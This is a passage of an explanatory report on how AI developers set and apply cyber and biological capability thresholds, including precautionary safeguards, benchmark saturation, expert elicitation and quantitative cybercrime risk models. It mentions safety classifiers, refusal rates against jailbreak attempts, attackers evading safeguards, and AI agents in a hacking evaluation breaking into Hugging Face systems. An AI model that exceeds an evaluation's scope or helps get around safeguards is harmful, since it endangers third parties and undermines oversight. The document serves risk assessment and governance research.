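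The thresholds also differ in what the model is compared with. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, and each of five successive models raises that by 4 percentage points. The fifth model adds only 4 points compared with the fourth, but 20 compared with a world without AI, so comparing each model only with the previous one would miss most of the increase. OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify no baseline.

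Companies also differ in what they must do after a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to a minimum level of protection for both of its biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. Its more ambitious standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet them alone.

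### Thresholds without numbers

None of the thresholds in the table contains a test score or a probability, which is typical of the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

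Those grades involve a good deal of judgement, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. They also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company could raise its score to 54% by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

Companies do give numerical thresholds in the reports they publish with individual models. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI treats a 30% jump between models on a set of biochemistry tests as a reason to investigate further; the actual gain was 1.35 percentage points. It also sets 50% correct as the level of concern on a test of identifying working proteins. OpenAI uses these thresholds to interpret single tests and does not say that any one of them would trigger safeguards by itself.

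Anthropic has defended not setting numerical triggers. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Saturation supports this argument. If a company had set a trigger in 2024 at 50% on Cybench, every leading model today would probably meet it, so it wouldn't distinguish between them. But without a fixed trigger, outsiders cannot check the company's decision. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

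### Claude Opus 4 and the biological safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with protections it had not used for any earlier model, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous ones. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, although it had done so for every earlier model. It had not determined that the model had crossed this threshold.

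That was enough because, since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, so a lack of evidence in either direction counted in favour of safeguards. Anthropic also said that using the protections early would let it improve them and reduce the inconvenience to users.

Almost a year later, in April 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for the far more capable Claude Mythos Preview that it was still "hard to be confident" whether a model passes the same threshold. Anthropic applied strong protections anyway and judged the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It also explained that once safeguards are in place, it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold, because less depends on the answer. This is a sensible use of limited testing time, but it means that precaution can remove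 the incentive to find out how dangerous the model is.

For the higher threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic used the other response and looked for evidence beyond written tests, relying on expert assessments and a trial with biology PhDs. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet the threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement. But it admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" if the threshold was read very literally.

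Anthropic then changed the wording in May 2026. To cross the new threshold, a model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"), which is harder than providing significant help. But the new threshold includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19, whereas the old one required damage far beyond it. It is therefore unclear whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross overall.

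The other two companies have also taken precautions in biology. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models might soon reach the High level, and rated ChatGPT Agent High the next month, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It still treated GPT-5.5 as High in 2026, despite mixed results. OpenAI reports that the model beat the median expert's 22.1% on virology troubleshooting but fell short of the experts' combined 54% on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols.

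Google DeepMind has an alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model reaches the full threshold. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but not the full one. Google DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to that model and to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### April 2026: one threshold and none

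OpenAI began preparing for models with High cyber capability before any of its models had reached that level. Axios reported in December 2025 that scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level. It first applied the rating in February 2026, and by April it was also treating GPT-5.5 as High.

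GPT-5.5 met a formal cyber threshold, but it was not the first model to do so. OpenAI still had to decide whether the model was Critical, and used a rule-out test. It gave GPT-5.5 large amounts of computing power to search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software projects. The model produced no working exploits of the highest severity against any of the projects in their standard configurations, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. The company released it with stronger cyber safeguards than its predecessor had, and offered less restricted versions to security professionals who applied for access.

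The test was much harder than a set of puzzles, so failing it was informative. But the same system card describes evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, so ruling out danger depended on OpenAI having tried at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a determined attacker would.

Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, which it announced that same month. Epoch AI later found that the model was better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Anthropic said that its decision to withhold the model from general release "does not stem from" its policy's requirements. It said it had seen the model find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and it expected that broad access could speed up attacks.

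Anthropic, the company without a threshold, thus imposed the tighter restriction. This is some evidence against judging a company's caution by its written thresholds, though Anthropic's model was stronger and arguably called for stronger measures. It is weaker evidence that thresholds are unnecessary, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview by choice and its policy would not have prevented a different choice under commercial pressure. OpenAI had committed in advance to safeguards for any High model, though it still had to judge for itself whether they were sufficient.

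Judgement became more important at Anthropic too, after Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left performance trends, which Anthropic called noisy and backward-looking, and reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective".

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI still ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next major model. According to the system card, the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Its later failures on AISI's Zero Energy range fit that assessment.

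On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

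OpenAI also slowed its training of new models, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate incident in which AI agents running a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for pausing one kind of training for two weeks and holding back its largest planned run for longer.

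OpenAI then looked for more evidence, and this time found signs of danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites the perfect ExploitBench score and adds that Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws on a version of the test rebuilt with more recent flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later.

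The process from "cannot rule out" to release took 27 days. OpenAI held that the threshold required stronger safeguards, which it had now built and tested, but did not forbid release. Its evidence included a reported refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra in tests where people tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. But a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defences that could catch a persistent attacker.

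OpenAI also had to use judgement when it called Astra Critical. The definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert tests that OpenAI described involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI interpreted its wording cautiously. Some critics had expected models to take longer to reach this level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and says the Critical one "sounds extremely high".

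### Is "cannot rule out" a good enough reason?

The argument for precaution is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. Unnecessary safeguards lose a company some money and annoy some customers. If the company releases a dangerous model without them, people may die, and withdrawing the model can't undo the harm. Better evidence also takes time. A trial with human participants can last for months, and the company may have released another model by then.

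The objection is that "cannot rule out" doesn't indicate how large the risk is. A company that wants to be 95% sure a model is safe will use the same words whether the chance of danger is 6% or 90%. The phrase also leaves out how much harm the ability would do.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors, and it expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by defenders. The commentary on OpenAI's framework adds that a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself, and that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse occurs. This argument is reasonable for most hacking but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack could be very large, and it doesn't apply to models that people can download.

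Precautionary labels can saturate, as tests do. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity, although their abilities differed a good deal. The public could learn from the label that each model needed safeguards, but not which one needed the most. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so its framework has no way to mark a model much more dangerous than Astra. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to reflect the capabilities of future models.

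A simple calculation shows when precaution is justified. Let p be the chance that a model has the dangerous ability, H the yearly harm that the ability would add without safeguards, e the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and c their yearly cost. Safeguards are worth having when

p × e × H > c

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent half of the harm that a dangerous ability would add. If the ability would add $10 billion of harm a year, the safeguards are worth the cost once p, the probability that the model has the ability, is above 1%. If it would add $200 million, p has to be above 50%. A company that cannot rule out the ability knows that p is not close to zero, which is enough to justify safeguards in the first case but not the second.

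A biological catastrophe could do so much harm that even a low probability of one justifies precautions, which supports what all three companies did. The case for precautions is harder to judge for hacking, where most attacks do limited damage and the total harm depends on how many more attacks succeed because of the model.

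## From a solved task to a probability of attack success

A company needs numbers for p and H to apply the rule p × e × H > c, and a benchmark score is neither. People who favour risk models think experts can supply these numbers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining their probability estimates. The experts look at what a model can do on a test, then estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed with the model's help.

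The main argument for asking experts is that there is little other evidence. AI-assisted attacks are too new for anyone to have counted how often they succeed at each level of model ability. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with serious accidents, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants. Another argument is that numerical estimates can be checked against what happens, whereas a word like "significant" is too vague to test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, that is strong evidence against the model.

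### Cybench as a scale

Experts need to know which tasks a model can solve and how hard those tasks are, not just the percentage it solves. Cybench suits this purpose because it records the fastest human team's time on each task.

Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, partly to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics and other common types of hacking puzzle. Human solving times were a good guide to what models could do. In 2024, most attempts succeeded on tasks that took people up to 11 minutes, and none succeeded on tasks that took longer. The human solving time of the hardest task a model can reliably complete is therefore a rough measure of its ability, rough because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult.

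Scores on Cybench rose quickly. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12.5% of the tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 55% that autumn. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, gives that model's score as about 100%, with 30 attempts at each task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task in all ten attempts, and concluded that Cybench was no longer "sufficiently informative" about the best models.

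These scores are not strictly comparable because testers gave the models different tools and numbers of attempts, and Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic also found that it had previously marked some correct answers as wrong. But a rise from 12.5% to 100% in two years is far too large for these differences to explain.

### The SaferAI pilot

In March 2025, when the best models could solve fewer than half of the tasks, the research organisation SaferAI asked experts what a higher score would mean for a criminal. Murray and colleagues began with a scenario in which a cybercrime group sends targeted emails to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The group gets into the company's systems, installs malware, spreads through the network, and then steals data or money, or demands a ransom.

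The scenario has six components: the number of groups that would try such an attack, the number of attempts each makes a year, the probability that the emails get them in, the probability that they develop and deploy working malware, the probability that they then achieve their aims, and the damage from each success. The experts estimated only the malware step. Murray and colleagues chose it because writing malware is close to programming, which several benchmarks test.

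The experts had to assume that the emails had already worked and that the group had full use of the model, either by evading its safeguards or by having its own copy. The pilot did not estimate how likely a group is to get that kind of access.

Murray and colleagues picked five Cybench tasks that were relevant to creating malware and ranged from easy to hard. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the probability that the group would succeed in creating malware with that model. They started from a 25% probability for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

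The two-hour online workshop allowed 15 minutes for each task. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading a description of the task and writing a first estimate with a short reason. They then saw one another's estimates, discussed them for five minutes, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, learn what the others think and estimate again. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts did not have to agree. The organisers averaged the final estimates.

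The estimates for the three hardest tasks come from only five people. SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but two of those could not attend and two left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two for misreading what they were asked. The organisers had split the panel into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and had put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Three of the five were in Group A and two were in Group B.

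The averages below come from the individual final estimates that Murray and colleagues published.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest team's time | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploiting a memory flaw in a small program | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Getting around limits on what a user can enter | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
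| Escaping from a restricted environment | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Getting past a firewall that protects a website | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues put the probability at 30% to 35% with the models of that time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that saturates Cybench. If nothing else in the scenario changed, an increase in the probability of this step from 25% to 58% would make successful attacks 2.3 times as common.

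Murray and colleagues estimated values for models that fall between the five tasks by fitting a curve with a Bayesian method, which gives less weight to tasks on which the experts disagreed more. A straight line is enough to show the idea. The US and UK government institutes found that the models of late 2024 reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes. A line between the averages for the 7-minute and 42-minute tasks gives 33% at 32 minutes, which is within the published range. At 11 minutes, the limit Zhang and colleagues found with a different set-up, the line gives 29%. The estimate of danger therefore depends partly on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities.

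Four Cybench tasks had taken longer than the 330-minute task, but Murray and colleagues considered them less relevant to malware. The pilot's figure for saturation therefore describes a model that has just reached the top of a shortened scale. Mythos Preview has very probably gone past that point.

### Why the experts split

For the hardest task, the three experts in Group A gave estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both gave 38%. None of these falls inside the published range of 40% to 65%, which could lead readers to think that the experts were unsure but roughly agreed.

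The groups disagreed along the same lines as the wider debate. Group A stressed criminals' limited technical skill and thought the harder puzzles came close to the complications of real malware. Group B thought that real malware development was much messier than any puzzle, and that few criminals would know how to get good work out of a model. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had made them think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

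The discussions may have widened the split. On the second task, every first estimate in Group B was lower than every first estimate in Group A. If the groups had been interchangeable, the chance of Group B's three estimates being the lowest of the seven would have been 1 in 35. Each group had already discussed the first task by then, so its members may have influenced one another. The groups may instead have differed from the start, and seven people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

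Discussion also seems to have corrected some mistakes. One expert first gave 75% for the easiest task, then lowered the estimate to 30% after hearing from the others.

Murray and colleagues call the problem the inference gap, the difference between what a test measures and what people infer from it about the real world. Both groups assumed the same test result, so measuring the model more accurately couldn't have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues therefore think building more capture-the-flag tasks will not help. They recommend uplift studies, combinations of tests with different weaknesses, and research into why experts disagree about what a test result means.

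RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tasks may be close to saturation and that tests should include active defenders. It also reports that one AI model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made against the same target. A benchmark that starts every attempt from scratch would miss these savings.

Experts in the pilot asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had and how good they were at using AI. Some of the spread in the estimates arose because the experts made different assumptions about these details. They also differed on whether "can solve" meant once or every time. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some experts felt pressure to give a higher number for each successive task.

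SaferAI fixed several of these problems in the larger study it published in December 2025. "Can solve" now meant succeeding in more than nine out of ten attempts and failing on most harder tasks. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest values they found plausible, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Skilled forecasters led the discussion. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, required up to 50 such estimates from each expert.

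The experts still made some odd judgements. Murray and colleagues report that one gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing, and that another gave the same answer for every task. They also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average, as people should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and only 0.08 for another.

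In another, more encouraging check, Murray and colleagues gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities for attacks without AI, three of which they had deliberately falsified. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that experts can spot a bad number when they can compare it with the historical record, though only one expert was tested, and only once. There is no such record for a model more capable than any that exists.

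SaferAI also had a language model make estimates in the role of various security experts. Its estimates were closer to those of the more cautious humans. Its responses expressed doubt that a model that had saturated Cybench would be very useful to attackers, because Cybench contains only capture-the-flag tasks. This is weak support for Group B, since the responses may just repeat a common criticism of such tests.

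### Conditional forecasts in biology

In the pilot, experts made estimates for one step of an attack. Another approach is to ask for the probability of the final harm if models reach a particular test result. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) took this approach for biology. The study was by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve predictions.

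The survey included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts had both biosecurity and laboratory experience. Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI models could do by early 2026.

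The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of practical laboratory questions on which OpenAI's o3 outscored individual experts. The generalists gave similar answers.

The participants associated that result with a fivefold increase in risk, and most expected no model to reach it until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

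A conditional forecast reflects everything that the condition would reveal about the world. An expert who expected this result in the 2030s would take its arrival by early 2026 as a sign that AI was advancing much faster than expected, and would raise the estimate for that reason too. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is therefore not an estimate of how much harm comes from skill at virology questions, and the experts' current estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5%.

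The two figures also show how unlikely the experts must have thought the result was. Suppose one forecaster held both median views and gave the result a probability q of occurring by early 2026. That outcome would contribute q × 1.5% to the total risk of 0.3%, so q could be at most 20%. It would be that high only if the forecaster saw no risk if the result did not occur by then.

A later survey by the institute suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates once a model had reached the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and experts in the second half of 2025, after o3 had matched the virologists. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, although the definition of an outbreak was broader and included any that caused $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the estimates ran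 from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. This was a different panel, and some of its members may not have known about o3's result, but the survey is still a reason not to treat 1.5% as experts' current estimate.

The same survey provided a rare check of expert judgement against a real outcome. Participants predicted the result of a trial in which some beginners attempted three laboratory tasks with AI models and the internet, and others with the internet alone. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three tasks. In the trial, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 40%, less accurate than the skilled forecasters' 16%.

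Experts underestimated how soon models would do well on a written test, and a largely different panel overestimated how much models would help beginners in the lab. Two cases are not enough to establish a pattern, but if this one is general, experts may expect models to reach a test result later than they do and also attach too much risk to that result.

After seeing the trial result, participants lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold difference in laboratory success raised the estimated risk to a little more than double the original 0.3%. The forecasters thought a lack of laboratory skill was an obstacle, but not the only one.

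The 2025 study also covered safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if the leading models remained closed and had protections against users who try to trick them, and if the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, so e in the earlier formula would be about 0.9. That figure applies only to the influenza scenario and depends on capable models staying closed, which no single company can guarantee.

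### When a saturated test stops being an indicator

SaferAI's pilot gave a probability for a model that saturates Cybench, yet its later method rejects saturated benchmarks. The method relies on key risk indicators, measurable quantities such as benchmark results that researchers use to set the numbers in a risk model. Murray and colleagues require three things of a benchmark before they use it in this way:

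- The best models score well below the maximum.
- Researchers in the field accept the benchmark as a good measure.
- Its tasks are relevant to the harm in question, in the judgement of independent experts.

A benchmark is easier to use for estimating the probability of attack success if it has a fixed scoring rule that doesn't rely on another AI system, a modest number of realistic tasks, and a clear order of difficulty. Uplift studies would be more informative, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model.

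SaferAI considered about two dozen hacking benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and the best score on it at the time was 12.5%. Neither benchmark covers skills such as deceiving people by email, so SaferAI had to assume that a model good at the benchmark tasks would be correspondingly good at those skills.

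Both positions make sense because a benchmark has two uses. It gives experts a series of hypothetical models to reason about, and it later shows where a real model falls in that series. Saturation does not affect the first use. In March 2025 the experts could make estimates for a model that solved the 330-minute task even though none existed, and those estimates are no more or less accurate now.

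Once a model solves every task, the benchmark can no longer be used to assign it a single probability of attack success. Let f(t) be the experts' average estimate of that probability when the hardest task a model can solve took the fastest team t minutes. A model whose hardest solved task took 244 minutes gets f(244), or 48%. For a model that solves everything, the benchmark gives only a lower bound on t. If stronger models help attackers at least as much as weaker ones, the estimate is at least f(330), or 58%, but the experts gave no estimates for longer tasks.

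Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both score about 100% on Cybench, so the pilot's curve gives them the same number. Anthropic also tested both models on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos Preview could use four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. A risk model that relied on Cybench would not reflect this difference.

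How much this matters depends on what the experts are estimating. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a step already at 58% can't even double, however capable the model is. The number of attackers and the damage per attack have no such limit. In the December study, Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed far more about these two quantities than about probabilities, and that the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Saturation therefore makes estimates of attacker numbers and damage less reliable than it makes estimates of probability, even though they were already the least certain.

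A benchmark may also saturate before the experts' work has been of much use. SaferAI's procedure takes specialists weeks or months of part-time work for a single scenario. The best score on Cybench was about 55% when SaferAI ran its calculations in October 2025, but four months later Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated the benchmark.

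## From probabilities to expected annual damage

Risk models turn the probability that an attack succeeds into expected yearly damage with a simple formula:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. To find out what an AI model adds, researchers estimate each number without the model (N₀, P₀, h₀) and with it (N₁, P₁, h₁), then take the difference:

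added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $2 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $200 million a year. With a new AI model, they make 1,300 attempts a year and succeed 15% of the time, which raises the expected harm to $390 million, an increase of $190 million. If the developer restricts access and cuts exposure to a tenth, the added harm falls to $19 million.

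In this example, the extra attempts alone would add $60 million and the higher success rate alone would add $100 million. The remaining $30 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate. An evaluator who estimated the two effects separately and added them would miss this $30 million.

The last step, from $190 million to $19 million, assumes that harm falls in proportion to exposure. Excluding 90% of users cuts harm by less than 90% if the remaining 10% include the most capable criminals.

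### Chains of steps and alternative routes

P usually covers several steps, all of which have to succeed. An attacker may need to get into a network, gain more control over it, move to other machines and then steal something. P is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Small improvements compound over a long chain, as in the earlier example of a 32-step attack, but one hard step can keep the overall success rate low. If four steps work 80% of the time and the fifth works 1% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.41% of attempts. Making the four easier steps certain raises that only to 1%.

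An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. Suppose a deceptive email gets an attacker in 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time. An attacker who tries both fails only if both fail, so if the two are independent, the probability of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. But a company with good security is likely to block both, which brings the true figure closer to 30%. An attacker who has time to try only one has at most a 30% chance of getting in.

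### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI, which ran the expert panels on Cybench, has built these calculations into a general method. Murray and colleagues divide it into six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of each step and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers who get no real help from AI.
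4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark results.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if a model reached a given result.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation into a range for the yearly damage.

The aim is to let regulators limit risk directly, as they do in aviation. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

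Cybercrime data are much poorer than aviation data, as one of SaferAI's baseline estimates shows. Murray and colleagues estimated how many criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They started with roughly 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 80 of those attacked small and medium-sized companies. About 40% of the 80 would both steal and lock data, and 29% of those would get in through a software flaw. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

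Each group would make about 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. Multiplying attempts per group by the number of groups gives a best guess of 2,000 attempts a year, with a low of 75 and a high of 20,000. This range does not yet include uncertainty about the probability of success or the damage.

The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for each number from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this many times. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one number may be pessimistic about the others.

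SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of attack and compared expected harm without AI to expected harm with the best models of autumn 2025:

| Attackers | Target | Attack | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amateur | Small and medium companies | Redirecting payments by email fraud | Largest rise |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Stealing data and demanding money | Rise |
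| One to three criminals | Small and medium companies | Stealing login details to sell | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Banks, shops and telecoms companies | Overloading online services | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Small and medium companies | Ransomware | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Large companies | Ransomware | Fall |
| Highly capable institutions | A regional electricity company | Sabotage | Rise |
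| Highly capable institutions | A major electricity company | Sabotage | Rise |
| A leading state's top unit | A defence contractor | Espionage | Fall |

Expected harm was even higher for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks SaferAI used, Cybench and BountyBench. Real models have since saturated Cybench, so the hypothetical case now applies to every number that depends on Cybench.

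Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium companies. For the other eight, SaferAI relied on its five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues compared the two panels on the ransomware scenario, which both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the rise in total harm were in places more than ten times as large. Such gaps grow quickly when the quantities are multiplied, so if three were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times smaller.

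The two falls look odd, since attackers who found AI unhelpful could choose not to use it. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled groups and sometimes mislead them. But the falls also come partly from how SaferAI turns a range into an average. For quantities, its formula adds the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, then divides by six. If the number of groups has a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a language model keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the limits to 8 and 14, the average drops to 10.3. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed their ranges in this way. The two falls are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders spies or large ransomware groups.

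No single factor accounted for the rises across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. That seems to conflict with the NCSC's emphasis on cheap, repeated attacks. But a language model produced most of the estimates of the effect on attempts, and its rationale was that more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't adapt. Adding up the nine results also wouldn't give total cyber risk, because each scenario is narrow and some feed into others. Stolen login details, for example, often lead to ransomware. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the field in general lacks a clear way to express a set of interacting scenarios as one measure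 of risk, or even as several.

### The $500 billion baseline

A company deciding whether to release a model would like to know how it would affect total annual damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore started with the world's yearly losses from cybercrime and divided them among kinds of attack.

Their total comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. Published estimates ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and some of the highest came from security companies, which benefit from alarming figures. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates and built their own from three sources:

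- A US survey of individuals, scaled up to the world, gave about $200 billion in direct losses.
- A British government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gave about $200 billion in losses and the cost of responding to attacks.
- Figures for security spending gave about $100 billion.

The sum is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of that sum. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound because many victims never report a crime.

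Lukosiute and colleagues' baseline includes online fraud as well as hacking, partly because criminals often use stolen data to commit fraud. It leaves out lost business, damaged reputations and stolen intellectual property, which are hard to price. It does count security spending, so if companies respond to AI by buying more protection, measured damage rises even when the protection works.

Because the total is so large, even a small percentage increase is a lot of money. A 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, a 2% increase would add $10 billion, and a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion. The total is uncertain by a factor of ten, so nobody could detect a 0.2% increase in it. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that researchers could not directly detect gradual increases caused by AI.

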